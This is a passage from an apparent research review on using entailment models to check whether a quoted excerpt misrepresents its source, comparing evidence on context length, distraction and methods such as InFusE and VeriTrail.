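
In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to determine whether added text does harm by distracting the model or simply by being there. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, as often as in the short versions, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%.

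Replacing the essays with blank spaces reduced the loss but did not remove it. In one example, the prompt stated that *x*1 is 100, that *x*2 equals *x*1 and that *x*3 is *x*2 + 46. After 25,000 blank tokens, the model's output repeated all three facts correctly but then said that *x*3 could not be worked out without more information. This error is much like an entailment model returning "neutral" when the premise contains all the necessary evidence. Du and colleagues also prevented two models from attending to the filler, so that it only added distance between the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 percentage points on every task.

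*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that conclusion. It reports that in long-context retrieval, where a model must find the right passage among others, rival passages cause most of the loss that comes with length. It also repeats the experiment with blocked filler, which it calls the only remaining evidence for an effect of length alone, and reports that the result fails a control.

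If length alone hurts the model's performance, moderate windows would probably be safe, since the shortest blocked filler in Du and colleagues' experiment had 3,750 tokens, far more than *W*₆. If rival passages hurt performance, even *W*₁ could be affected, because the sentences next to an excerpt are rarely blank or off-topic. In a report of a drug trial, they will mention the same patients, hospitals and treatment, so they resemble evidence for the claim more than random filler does.

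Khan and T compared several kinds of filler at lengths closer to those of ordinary windows. They raised Laya's limit to 2,048 tokens so that nothing was cut, and added the filler before, around or after the evidence. The standard version was right this often:

| Added text | None | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia sentences | 79% | 65% | 61% | 57% |
| Office notices | 79% | 61% | 52% | 52% |
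| Texts from other tasks | 79% | 48% | 46% | 42% |

The texts from other tasks did the most harm. They looked like the material that Laya normally judges but were irrelevant to the question. Most of the loss appeared within the first 100 to 300 tokens, roughly what *W*₂ to *W*₅ add to a one-sentence excerpt. The same windows looked safe in Schuster and colleagues' experiment.

Schuster and colleagues' result should carry more weight here, because they tested an entailment model on documents that people had written for other purposes. Khan and T built their documents artificially and had a language model write and label the evidence, and they warn against assuming the effect is the same size in real documents. But their experiment is a better test of distraction, since they changed only the filler.

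They also found that accuracy depended on where the evidence appeared. With 800 tokens of office notices, the standard version was right 62% of the time when the evidence came first, 51% when it came last and 42% when it was in the middle. Nested windows normally put the excerpt in the middle. In another test, adding more text before the evidence usually lowered accuracy further, but adding more after it did not. A cautious user could therefore extend the window forwards first, which would be enough to find sentence 3 of the drug report. But this would miss a warning that comes before the excerpt, such as a sentence saying that the next lines are from a builder's brochure.

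In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined the inner workings of text-generating models to find out how irrelevant text impairs them. Their main example is the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front of it lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1, on the raw scale that a model converts into probabilities. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3, almost as much as the 2.6 drop caused by the false statement that the capital is Munich.

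In the parts of the model that the researchers linked to the damage, most of the loss came from weaker support for "Berlin" from the rest of the input, including the question's own words. The words about computers did little to oppose "Berlin" directly. If entailment models work similarly, an irrelevant sentence could reduce the support a model draws from an excerpt without contradicting or qualifying the excerpt. A soft flip would then look the same as one caused by a real but mild qualification.

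### False alarms and hidden reversals

Most of the experiments above concern answers that should have stayed the same, so they bear mainly on false alarms. A model can also fail by accepting a claim that the longer text does not support. For an excerpt that entails the claim when read alone, the possibilities are:

| Effect of the surrounding text | Verdict on the window | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
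| Leaves the support intact | Entailment | Correctly no flip |
| Leaves the support intact | Neutral or contradiction | False alarm |
| Removes the support | Neutral or contradiction | Correct flip |
| Removes the support | Entailment | Hidden reversal |

The paper by Laban and colleagues opens with an example of a model's error. The model received a news text as the premise and a three-sentence summary as the claim, and gave a probability of 0.91 that the text entailed the summary, although nothing in the text supported the summary's last sentence. When the model compared that sentence with each sentence of the text separately, the highest entailment probability was 0.04.

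This text had only four sentences, so even a narrow window might produce such an error. But the claim was also long, and the text supported its first two sentences. The model may have erred because the claim was mostly right. Limiting each claim to a single point should make this error less likely.

If a model made the same mistake with the drug report, it would give a high entailment probability to both sentence 2 alone and sentences 1 to 3. The verdict would not flip, so the excerpt would pass as fair. A missed reversal is more dangerous than a false alarm, which at least leads someone to look at the passage.

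An entailment model might also miss a reversal because of the order of the sentences. When Khan and T put two short texts with conflicting answers next to each other, the standard version of Laya followed the later one 68% of the time in questions about sentiment. With 100 to 400 tokens between the texts, it followed each about equally often, and with 900 it usually followed the earlier one. If an entailment model also favoured the later of two neighbouring texts, it would respond more to a correction just after the excerpt than to one just before it. That would be reasonable when an author revises a claim, but wrong when the earlier sentence attributes the excerpt's opinion to someone else.

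Both kinds of error make a flip less informative. One way to express its value is as a ratio:

*R* = *P*(flip | misleading excerpt) / *P*(flip | fair excerpt)

If *R* is 1, a flip gives no information about whether the excerpt is misleading. In the invented example at the end of the previous section, the check caught 80% of misleading excerpts and raised a false alarm on 10% of fair ones, so *R* was 8. If a less reliable model caught only 60% and raised a false alarm on 30%, *R* would fall to 2. Among the same 1,000 excerpts, of which 50 are misleading, the check would then give 30 correct warnings and 285 false ones, so fewer than one warning in ten would be correct.

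Judging only short passages would avoid many of these errors, but it would leave out the context that shows an excerpt is misleading. Sentence 3 of the drug report, "Once age was taken into account, the difference disappeared", mentions neither the drug nor hospital stays. A model that received it alone would probably call it neutral toward the claim, and one that received only sentence 2 would call the claim entailed. A model needs both sentences together to detect the reversal. Critics may be right that the verdict on the excerpt is usually more accurate as a judgment of the excerpt itself, but for misleading excerpts it is wrong about whether the source supports the claim.

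### Whether newer models solve the problem

Supporters of the check can reply that much of this evidence comes from old or small models. Adding VitaminC showed how much better training can help, and some larger language models have also done well. Du and colleagues tested three commercial models with up to 30,000 blank tokens between the evidence and the question. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes when adding three numbers from a list, a task on which the smaller Llama model lost 48 points. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any task. But larger models did not always do well, and a Claude model of the same period lost 67.6 points on multiple-choice questions.

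Training on longer texts can also help. In *SynClaimEval* (2025), language models became better at verifying claims as the documents in their training data grew longer. Llama clearly improved after the training, but Qwen, which started out stronger, ended up worse than before, so the method may mainly help weak models catch up.

Such gains carry over to some kinds of irrelevant text but not others. Khan and T trained one version of Laya only on short texts and another on the same texts plus longer copies padded with office notices. The second version was 19.2 points more accurate when the filler was new office notices, and 13.2 points more accurate when it was encyclopedia sentences, which were not used in training. With texts from other tasks as filler, the advantage disappeared (−2.0 points, within the margin of error). The training taught the model to ignore neutral padding, but not text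 that looked like evidence. Ignoring text that looks like evidence matters more for the check, since the sentences around an excerpt are usually on the same subject.

A model can score well on long-text benchmarks and still be distracted by irrelevant text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that adding long-text training data raised a language model's scores on standard long-text benchmarks, but its accuracy on factual questions was still 30–40% lower when irrelevant documents preceded the questions. Training on questions accompanied by irrelevant text cut the loss to 10%. A user choosing a model for the check should therefore look for evidence of this kind of training rather than for a large input limit.

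Kukreja and colleagues reduced distraction without any training. They stopped about ten of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, from drawing on the added context when the model produced an answer. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks and largely preserved the benefit of helpful context. The method requires access to the model's internals, and someone must specify which part of the input is context. The check would easily meet the second requirement because it adds the context itself.

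Results on fact-checking are less encouraging. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), language models judged claims with the correct evidence always somewhere in the input. Accuracy was generally lower with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens than with 2,000. Qwen3-32B was the steadiest model, but both Qwen3 models did worse at 4,000 tokens than at 2,000 and partly recovered at 8,000. In a series of very wide windows, a dip like that could make a verdict flip and then flip back because of length alone.

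Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six automatic methods for checking summaries of science fiction, legal and scientific texts. The methods became less reliable when a claim contained a lot of information and resembled many parts of the source, which is likely with a research paper that repeats its main result in every section. Giving the methods more of the source made their scores steadier in some domains, which counts against the view that models should judge only short passages, but no method was consistently reliable.

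A model that ignores irrelevant text may also ignore text that should change its verdict. In the experiment by Sadhu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 hardly ever changed its answer after an irrelevant fact, but it also rarely gave up a conclusion that a new fact had defeated. The two results came from different kinds of problem, so they don't prove that one trait causes the other. But a model with both traits would raise hardly any false alarms and still miss most misleading excerpts. Tests that only add irrelevant text would make such a model look ideal for the check.

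## The view that the window should grow only as far as the claim needs

If wide windows distract a model and bare excerpts hide corrections, a compromise is to start with a short premise and add text gradually until the verdict stops changing. The evidence needed might then range from one sentence to ten, depending on the claim. This approach requires rules for choosing the next piece of text and for stopping. The rules in existing systems work well for finding support that an excerpt lacks, but they often miss text that takes support away.

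### How InFusE builds a premise

The most detailed version of this idea comes from research on summaries. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, wanted to know whether each sentence of a machine-written summary follows from the original document. The summary sentence serves as the claim. Their method, InFusE, has no excerpt to start from, so it picks its own evidence from the document:

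1. Run the entailment model on each document sentence, with the sentence as premise, and record the entailment probability.
2. Swap the two texts, so that the claim is the premise, and record the entailment probability again.
3. Add the two probabilities and rank the document sentences by the total.
4. Start the premise with the top sentence and record the neutral probability.
5. Add the next sentence in the ranking and run the model again.
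6. Repeat step 5 until the neutral probability stops falling, then take the entailment probability as the claim's score.

With *R*ᵢ for the premise after *i* sentences and *u* for the neutral probability, the method stops at the first *i* for which

*u*(*R*ᵢ) ≥ *u*(*R*ᵢ₋₁)

The swap in step 2 helps with long claims. Suppose the claim is "The trial ran at six hospitals and enrolled 400 patients". The sentence "The trial ran at six hospitals" doesn't entail the whole claim, so it gets a low score in the usual direction. But the claim does entail the sentence, so the swapped score is high and the sentence moves up the ranking.

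Under the stopping rule, a falling neutral probability counts as progress because it means the premise is starting to entail or contradict the claim. When the probability rises, the latest sentence has presumably not helped.

The researchers let the premise vary in size because summary sentences vary in how much of the document they use. Judging by shared words, they estimated that 18–48% of summary sentences combine material from more than one document sentence. In at least half of those cases, the document sentences did not fit within a five-sentence window, which is the size of *W*₂ for a one-sentence excerpt. The combinations spanned 15 sentences or more in 64% of cases for government reports and 71% for chemistry papers. Fifteen sentences is about 450 tokens, which is beyond the length at which the model of Schuster and colleagues began to fail.

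These figures probably exaggerate the problem for quotations, because a person who quotes a source usually copies one passage, while a summariser combines scattered sentences on purpose. Shared words also show where a claim's support comes from, but not where the source qualifies it.

### Results and cost

Zhang and colleagues tested InFusE on seven kinds of summary, including summaries of news, meetings, scientific papers and government reports. They measured how well each method's scores separated faithful summaries from unfaithful ones, on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. In the table, *M* is the number of sentences in the document and *k* is the average number that InFusE selects:

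| Premise | Average score | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 58.7 | 1 |
| Best single sentence | 63.8 | *M* |
| Five sentences (Schuster and colleagues' method) | 62.6 | *M* + 1 |
| InFusE with a fixed number of sentences | 65.0 | 2*M* + 1 |
| InFusE | 65.8 | 2*M* + *k* + 1 |

(For documents that exceeded the model's input limit, the whole-document method scored several pieces and averaged them.)

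InFusE had the highest average of the five, but its stopping rule added little, because the score was only 0.8 points lower with a fixed number of sentences. Ranking in both directions probably mattered more, since performance fell when the researchers removed the swapped scores. The stopping rule does save users from choosing a number in advance, and no single number would suit every source. InFusE selected an average of 1.8 sentences for one news collection and 4.9 for scientific papers.

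InFusE's advantage over the whole-document method also varied by type of text. On scientific papers, InFusE scored 71.4 and the whole-document method 62.8. On one collection of short news articles, the scores were 73.4 and 72.8. InFusE scored 54.1 on chemistry papers and 52.2 on meetings, which is not much better than guessing.

The whole-document method gave scores close to zero to most of the summary sentences that human annotators had judged faithful, which supports the worry about false alarms. Averaging over pieces may explain part of this, because most pieces of a long document are unrelated to a given claim. But a user who compared these scores with the score for a good excerpt would still see many soft flips without any context loss.

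For a scientific paper of 150 sentences, InFusE would need about 300 model calls per claim, nearly all of them for ranking. Comparing an excerpt with *W*₁, *W*₂ and *W*₃ takes only four calls. Zhang and colleagues suggest skipping the swapped direction for sentences that already score well, which would eliminate some of InFusE's calls.

InFusE also did badly on much longer sources. In their tests of VeriTrail, Metropolitansky and Larson also ran InFusE on claims about whole books and about a collection of 1,479 news articles. Its balanced accuracy was 59.5% for the books and 50.1% for the news. Even with the most lenient threshold they tried, it accepted only 0.3% of the news claims that the articles supported. A lower threshold would have accepted more, but InFusE's scores separated the supported claims from the others only slightly better than chance.

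### How a growing premise can miss the correction

Zhang and colleagues designed InFusE to test whether a document contains support for a claim. A misleading excerpt already appears to support the claim, so a check for misleading excerpts has to find the text that cancels that support. Both of InFusE's rules make that text hard to find.

In the drug report, sentence 2 ("Patients given the drug left hospital two days earlier") would almost certainly rank first for the claim that the drug shortens hospital stays. Sentence 3 ("Once age was taken into account, the difference disappeared") would get a low score in both directions, because it looks neutral when read alone. Sentence 4, about the six hospitals, might well rank above it. With invented probabilities, the next step could go either of two ways:

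| Premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 2 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Sentences 2 and 4 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Sentences 2 and 3 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

If sentence 4 comes next, the neutral probability rises from 0.12 to 0.15 and the method stops without ever adding sentence 3.

If sentence 3 comes next, the neutral probability rises to 0.52 and the method also stops. The paper's prose and pseudocode differ on which premise then gives the final score. In the prose, it is the premise that includes the last sentence added, which would give 0.22 and correctly withdraw the support. In the pseudocode, the method goes back to the premise before that sentence, which gives 0.86, so it discards the correction because adding it raised the neutral probability.

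The researchers acknowledge that InFusE can stop too early, and suggest letting it continue unless the neutral probability rises by a large margin. That would help in the first case, where the rise is small. In the second case the rise is large, so the pseudocode would still discard sentence 3.

Corrections that support the opposite of the claim fare better under the stopping rule. Suppose the report also said that patients given the drug stayed in hospital longer once age was taken into account. Adding that sentence would raise the probability of contradiction and might lower the neutral probability, so the method would keep it. But the ranking rewards entailment, and a sentence that contradicts the claim would be near the bottom. (Schuster and colleagues' method also selects the sentences that most strongly contradict the claim, which should help with this kind of correction but not with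 sentence 3.)

### Adding neighbours or adding relevant sentences

A window can grow by *adjacency*, adding the sentences next to the excerpt as the nested windows do, or by *relevance*, adding the sentences that seem to bear most on the claim, wherever they are. In the drug report, adjacency adds sentence 3 at the first step, while relevance may never add it.

Nearby corrections probably often share few words with the claim, because an author who has just described a result can refer to it as "the difference" or "this effect". The author has to name the subject again when correcting the claim much later. If a limitations section 60 sentences after the excerpt said "The shorter hospital stays in the drug group reflect the patients' ages", a ranking by relevance would have a good chance of finding it. A window wide enough to reach that sentence would contain about 3,600 tokens.

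Models identify relevant sentences more accurately when they also receive the surrounding text. For *WICE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) collected claims from Wikipedia and the web pages cited for them, and trained a model to pick out the sentences that supported each claim. When the model also received 128 tokens of surrounding text with each candidate sentence, its F1 score rose from 49.0 to 67.4. A model with additional training on other entailment data improved only from 62.0 to 64.8.

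The effect on verdicts was smaller. When another model judged claims from the seven best sentences, its F1 score was 71.1 when the selector ignored the surrounding text and 72.9 when the selector used it. With evidence sentences chosen by human annotators, the score was 78.0. Better selection could therefore improve verdicts further, but the annotators were marking support, so a selector that matched their choices perfectly could still leave out sentence 3.

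A method designed for this check could keep the excerpt in the premise and add every other sentence one at a time, to find the one that lowers the entailment probability most. This would find sentence 3, because the model would read it together with sentence 2. It would also find a distant correction without including all the text in between. However, each added sentence is another chance for error. If each irrelevant sentence had a 1% chance of flipping the verdict, independently of the others, a fair excerpt from a report with 40 other sentences would have a 33% chance of a false alarm. Adding a few neighbours first, and then only the most relevant distant sentences, would reduce that risk.

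### Escalating when the first verdict is uncertain

A simpler method grows the premise in one large step, and only when the first text is not enough. *DEEPSCIVERIFY* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for citations in scientific writing. GPT-5.4 first judges the claim from the cited paper's abstract. If the verdict is "supports" or "contradicts", the system returns it. If the verdict is "not enough information", the system searches the full paper for the two passages most similar to the claim, and GPT-4 gives a new verdict from those passages and the abstract.

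On 91 test claims, the system reached an F1 score of 86.7, compared with 82.2 for the best model that saw only abstracts. The difference is about four claims. The choice of models mattered as well as the extra text. When GPT-4 did both jobs, its score fell from 82.2 to 81.3.

The system settled 61 claims from the abstract, and 57 of those verdicts were correct. It escalated the other 30:

| Result of reading further | Claims |
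|---|---|
| Changed to the correct verdict | 13 |
| Changed to a wrong verdict | 7 |
| Correctly stayed at "not enough information" | 9 |
| Wrongly stayed at "not enough information" | 1 |

Of the 20 changed verdicts, 13 were correct, which is a poor rate if every change counts as a discovery. The true rate may be higher, because the dataset pairs each claim with an abstract, and the full paper may support a claim that the abstract leaves open. Some of the seven changes marked wrong could therefore be right about the paper.

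The larger problem is that the system reads further only when the evidence seems insufficient, and a misleading excerpt seems sufficient. Such a system will help with incomplete excerpts but overlook misleading ones. Suppose an abstract reports shorter hospital stays and the age adjustment appears only in the body of the paper. The first verdict would be "supports", and the system would never look at the body. The same condition explains why it could not recover from its four wrong verdicts on abstracts.

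A more cautious first model would reduce this risk without removing it. In a separate test on 565 claims, GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract supported, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "supports" for 34% of the claims that the abstract left open. In the first stage, GPT-5.4's mistakes would only lead to extra reading, but Claude's would end the process with a wrong answer.

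When DeepSciVerify reads further, it reports only the second verdict. Reporting both would be easy, but it would reveal only changes from "not enough information" to another verdict, because DeepSciVerify reads further only when the first verdict is "not enough information".

The claim can also determine how much text to read. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool for peer reviewers. One of its search modes divides a cited paper into overlapping windows of three sentences, or five if the claim is causal or predictive. The drug claim is causal, so the tool would use five-sentence windows. Because it does not centre its windows on an excerpt, one that included sentence 2 could still end there.

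By default, Ref Verifier skips the windows and gives a language model the whole paper. In tests on full papers, this found the annotated evidence 68% of the time, compared with 69% for the best window-based search. The tool gives a single verdict with an explanation and a link to the passage in the paper. A reviewer can read the text around the passage but has no earlier verdict to compare with this one.

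### Judging selected sentences with their passages

VeriTrail, Metropolitansky and Larson's system for tracing unsupported statements, comes closest to using a changed verdict as evidence. It checks text that a language model produced in several stages, such as a summary of summaries of a book. It starts from the final text and works back towards the source, judging the same claim at each stage.

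At each stage, a language model selects sentences that strongly imply that all or part of the claim is true or false. To avoid ambiguous pronouns, VeriTrail judges a sentence from the original source with its whole passage. For a sentence from an intermediate text, the model that gives the verdict receives a summary of the selected evidence instead.

Passing on the whole passage would also help with the drug report. The selecting model might choose only sentence 2 as relevant, but the judging model would still receive the correction in sentence 3 if both sentences were in the same passage.

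VeriTrail reports the verdict from every stage along with the selected sentences. When a claim ends up unsupported, the system looks for the last stage where the claim still seemed supported and treats the texts that supplied the evidence there as the likely origin of the error. The verdict flips between stages of writing rather than between windows of one source. The two premises may share no wording, so the comparison is less controlled than one between nested windows.

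The experiments also show how much depends on when a system stops. VeriTrail stops after a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row. The researchers compared one with three:

| Verdicts needed to stop | Source | Unsupported claims caught | "Not fully supported" verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Books | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| Three | Books | 70.8% | 75.6% |
| One | News | 89.8% | 55.1% |
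| Three | News | 55.9% | 84.5% |

Waiting for three such verdicts gave the system more chances to find support it had missed, so it wrongly rejected fewer claims, but it also had more chances to accept an unsupported one. Someone using nested windows would face a similar choice between reporting the first flip and waiting to see whether it lasts.

Metropolitansky and Larson also varied how many sentences the selecting model received at once, from 20 to 320. They expected short inputs to leave out needed context, such as who "He" is in "He later worked at Company B", and long inputs to make the model miss evidence. The best size was 40 sentences for news and 160 for books, although 40 did almost as well for books, and 320 did worse than the best size for both. These results come from only six books and seven news questions, but they suggest that the right amount of context depends on the kind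 of text.

### Rewriting the excerpt to stand alone

A person or a language model can rewrite an excerpt to make sense by itself, instead of adding sentences to it. For example, "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010" becomes "John Smith served as CEO of Company X from 2006 to 2010". The premise stays short, so it resembles the entailment model's training data, and it includes no irrelevant neighbouring sentences.

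This works best for incomplete excerpts, where a name or a date is missing. Even then, the missing information may not fit into a sentence. Kamoi and colleagues considered rewriting claims this way and found some hard to rewrite briefly. One of their examples begins "The fresco is of figures", and identifying the fresco would take a good deal of description. Ref Verifier also rewrites claims with unclear pronouns, and offers the reviewer a choice of interpretations. In the check, any such rewriting has to happen before the first verdict.

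Misleading excerpts are harder to rewrite well. Sentence 2 of the drug report has no unclear pronoun, so a model that only fills in missing references might leave it almost unchanged. A better rewrite would be "Patients given the drug left hospital two days earlier, but the difference disappeared once age was taken into account". To write that, the model has to detect that sentence 3 undermines sentence 2, which is most of what the check is meant to find. If it misses this, the rewritten sentence will be just as misleading as the original but will look more complete.

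Rewriting an excerpt can also introduce errors. When VeriTrail selects sentences, the language model returns only their ID numbers and ordinary software retrieves the exact words, so the model cannot invent a quotation. A rewritten excerpt lacks this guarantee. For intermediate texts, VeriTrail uses summaries in place of the selected sentences, but it keeps the original sentences in its report so that a user can compare them with the summaries.

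If the entailment model is run only on the rewritten excerpt, a correction restored by the rewriting will lower the score, but the user won't be able to tell that the original quotation was misleading. The user could run the model on both versions and report any change in the verdict, but that change may come from the new wording and not from the restored context. Nested windows avoid this second problem by keeping the excerpt word for word in every premise.

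## How often an excerpt depends on its surroundings

The three views differ first on how often the text around an excerpt matters. If it rarely matters, most verdict flips will be errors, and the critics who would judge only short passages will be right in practice. If it often matters, the check may be worth running despite some false alarms.

Published rates range from about one case in ten to almost one in two, but they measure different things. Most are based on excerpts that need context to be understood, which are probably much more common than excerpts that mislead.

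### Evidence sentences in scientific abstracts

In *MULTIVERS*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) studied systems that check a scientific claim against a paper's abstract. Many such systems select the sentences relevant to the claim and judge it from those alone. Wadden and colleagues argue that an extracted sentence can lose the meaning of an acronym, the noun a pronoun refers to, or the conditions under which a finding holds.

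The main example is the claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms. One abstract reports "no supporting evidence to discourage the use of ibuprofen". By itself, that finding could be about any illness, but an earlier part of the abstract mentions a feared link between ibuprofen and COVID-19 infection, which shows that the finding is about COVID-19.

An annotator checked 128 pairs of claim and evidence from SciFact, a dataset of claims based on citations in biomedical papers. In 82 pairs, the evidence sentences justified the verdict on their own. In the other 46 (36%), they justified it only when read with the rest of the abstract. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 45%. Unexplained acronyms appeared in 48 of the 128 pairs, but the 46 don't include pairs where an acronym was the only problem, because a model can often match an acronym to its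 full form by the letters.

The 36% is a rate of incomplete excerpts. Annotators had chosen each sentence because, within its abstract, it justified the abstract's verdict on the claim. Sentence 2 of the drug report would not have qualified as support, because the report goes on to undermine the claim. A more typical case in the sample is the sentence "Most errors occurred when giving bolus doses", used as evidence about mistakes in giving intravenous drugs. (A bolus is a dose given all at once.) The sentence doesn't specify the kind of error, but the abstract's stated objectives do, and they confirm what a reader would guess.

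The rate of dependence also varies with who picks the sentences. When two annotators independently labelled 151 claims and abstracts, they largely agreed on the verdicts (an F1 score of 89.1) but much less on which sentences contained the evidence (67.4). An annotator who preferred longer or more explicit evidence would have produced a lower rate from the same abstracts.

### Whole abstracts against extracted sentences

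Wadden and colleagues also compared three ways of judging the claims, all using the same type of language model. Their own system, MultiVerS, reads the whole abstract. A pipeline system selects sentences and judges the claim from those, as it did in training. A hybrid takes the trained MultiVerS model but lets it judge the claim only from the sentences it has selected. Their F1 scores on the 128 pairs were:

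| System | Text used in training | Text used for the verdict | Self-contained evidence | Context-dependent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiVerS | Whole abstract | Whole abstract | 84.5 | 72.7 |
| Pipeline | Evidence sentences | Selected sentences | 90.7 | 70.0 |
| Hybrid | Whole abstract | Selected sentences | 68.7 | 23.1 |

The pipeline beat MultiVerS when the evidence was self-contained, as critics of wide windows would expect, and was only slightly worse when it was not. With plenty of training data, the two were also close on full datasets. The pipeline led by less than a point on two collections of COVID-19 claims, and MultiVerS led by 1.6 points on SciFact. (With no training data from the target dataset, MultiVerS was far ahead, at 46.7 against 22.5 on SciFact.)

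The pipeline's training data paired incomplete sentences with firm verdicts, so it learned to give firm verdicts on insufficient evidence. Wadden and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why it did well on context-dependent evidence. An entailment model with this tendency would often give an incomplete excerpt the verdict that the full context would justify. The verdict would then stay the same as the window grew, so the check would not reveal that the excerpt lacked context.

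The comparison between MultiVerS and the hybrid is close to the proposed check, because one trained model judges the same claim from a whole abstract and from an excerpt. The reported recall scores make it possible to work out how many verdicts were correct:

| Evidence | Pairs | Correct from whole abstract | Correct from selected sentences | Verdicts that must have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
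| Self-contained | 82 | 68 | 45 | At least 23 (28%) |
| Context-dependent | 46 | 28 | 6 | At least 22 (48%) |

Changes were more common when the context mattered, but they were far from rare when it did not. Some of the 23 may have occurred because the model selected the wrong sentences. Others probably occurred because the model was trained on whole abstracts rather than such short inputs, the reverse of the problem critics raise about wide windows. Either way, many of the changes on self-contained evidence would be false alarms. Most of these went from "not enough information" to a firm verdict, so a user looking only for lost support would ignore them.

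### Sentence labels and section labels

A more direct way to measure dependence is to label the same claim against single sentences and against the longer text that contains them. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues did this in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (2021), for a dataset now known as AmbiFC. Crowd workers turned yes-or-no questions from search-engine users into nearly 11,000 claims, such as "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild". For each claim, workers read a Wikipedia article in sections of about ten sentences. They highlighted any sentence that was enough to persuade them the claim was true or false, and gave a verdict on the whole section.

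The two levels disagreed this often:

| Verdict on the section | Sections with a sentence that points elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 11.3% also contain a refuting sentence |
| Refutes the claim | 23.1% also contain a supporting sentence |
| Neutral | 10.3% contain a supporting or refuting sentence |

So in almost a quarter of the refuting sections, a writer could quote a sentence in favour of a claim that the section rejects. In about a tenth of the neutral sections, a writer could quote one that seems to settle a question the section leaves open, as sentence 2 does in the drug report.

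These figures count sections containing at least one sentence that would mislead if quoted alone, though nobody had quoted the sentences. A section with one misleading sentence and five fair ones counts the same as a section with only a misleading one, so the share of misleading sentences could be considerably lower. But some cases could also be missing from the figures, because the workers could see the whole section, and a worker who had just read a correction might not highlight the sentence it corrected.

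Thorne and colleagues also tested how well the sentence labels predict the section's verdict. The majority label of the evidence sentences, or "neutral" where there were none, matched the verdict for 91.0% of the sections in the test set. This makes context look less important than it is, because more than half of the sections contained no evidence and matched automatically. If the 10.3% in the table also holds for the test set, about 47% of its sections contained at least one evidence sentence, and the error rate among those was about 19%, since all the mismatches must be there.

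Some of these differences arose because workers interpreted the same evidence differently, not because of context. Workers agreed completely on 63,201 sections. They split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366, between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778, and between "supported" and "refuted" on 6,248. Overall agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.361, though it rose to 0.522 for the opening sections of articles.

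Vague claims caused further differences. About 15% of the claims had both supporting and refuting sections, often because the claim did not specify a place or time. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the UK but false in the USA. If an excerpt about the UK appeared near a passage about the USA, a wide window could reverse the verdict even though the excerpt was fair. Adding the country to the claim would prevent this.

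When a section did contain evidence on both sides, models had trouble weighing it. Thorne and colleagues gave a RoBERTa model the evidence sentences that the workers had highlighted. The model wrongly answered "supported" 15.7% of the time when every sentence refuted the claim, and 40.7% of the time when the section refuted the claim but included some supporting sentences. In the check, such an error would be a hidden reversal.

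Results on the dataset do little to settle the dispute over premise length, because accuracy was nearly the same for a model that judged whole sections (75.0%) and one that judged automatically selected sentences (75.5%).

### Excerpts cut off from what they refer to

How often an incomplete excerpt causes a flip depends on how the model handles a missing name. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, confirm that entailment models tend to treat the premise and the claim as being about the same people and events, as their training data does. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the claim is that a man is driving down a lonely road. All five annotators called this a contradiction, which makes sense only if both sentences describe the same scene. Chen and colleagues found unclear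 references of this kind in 47% of 500 sampled SNLI pairs and 46% of 500 sampled MNLI pairs.

Their benchmark, RefNLI, tests what happens when the assumption may not hold. They searched Wikipedia for sentences related to a set of claims and ran an entailment model on the results. They then sampled only sentences that came from the wrong article but that the model had labelled as entailing or contradicting the claim. They read the 1,143 pairs themselves and judged 905 to be neutral, 135 ambiguous, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments.

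On these pairs, Chen and colleagues report error rates of over 80% among models' contradiction verdicts and over 50% among their entailment verdicts. For a model trained on five standard datasets together, 84% of contradiction verdicts and 74% of entailment verdicts were wrong. The rates varied with the training data, and a model trained only on MNLI was wrong in 37% of its entailment verdicts. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general language model given eight worked examples, was wrong in 63% of its contradiction verdicts and 43% of its entailment verdicts.

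These numbers don't estimate how often an ordinary excerpt will fool a model, because the benchmark consists of pairs on which a similar model had given a firm verdict. The scores reported for the model trained on all five datasets add up to only 1,008 pairs, so they appear to leave out the 135 ambiguous ones. If so, the errors occurred on pairs that a careful reader could have labeled correctly.

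Of all the pairs, the ambiguous ones most resemble a badly cut excerpt. In one, the claim is that Sabbir Khan made his debut as a director in 2001, and the premise is that "he" made his debut in 2009. The premise contradicts the claim if "he" is Khan. The model labeled the pair a "contradiction", although the premise doesn't identify "he". An excerpt such as "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010" has the same problem, and a model is likely to treat "he" as the person named in the claim.

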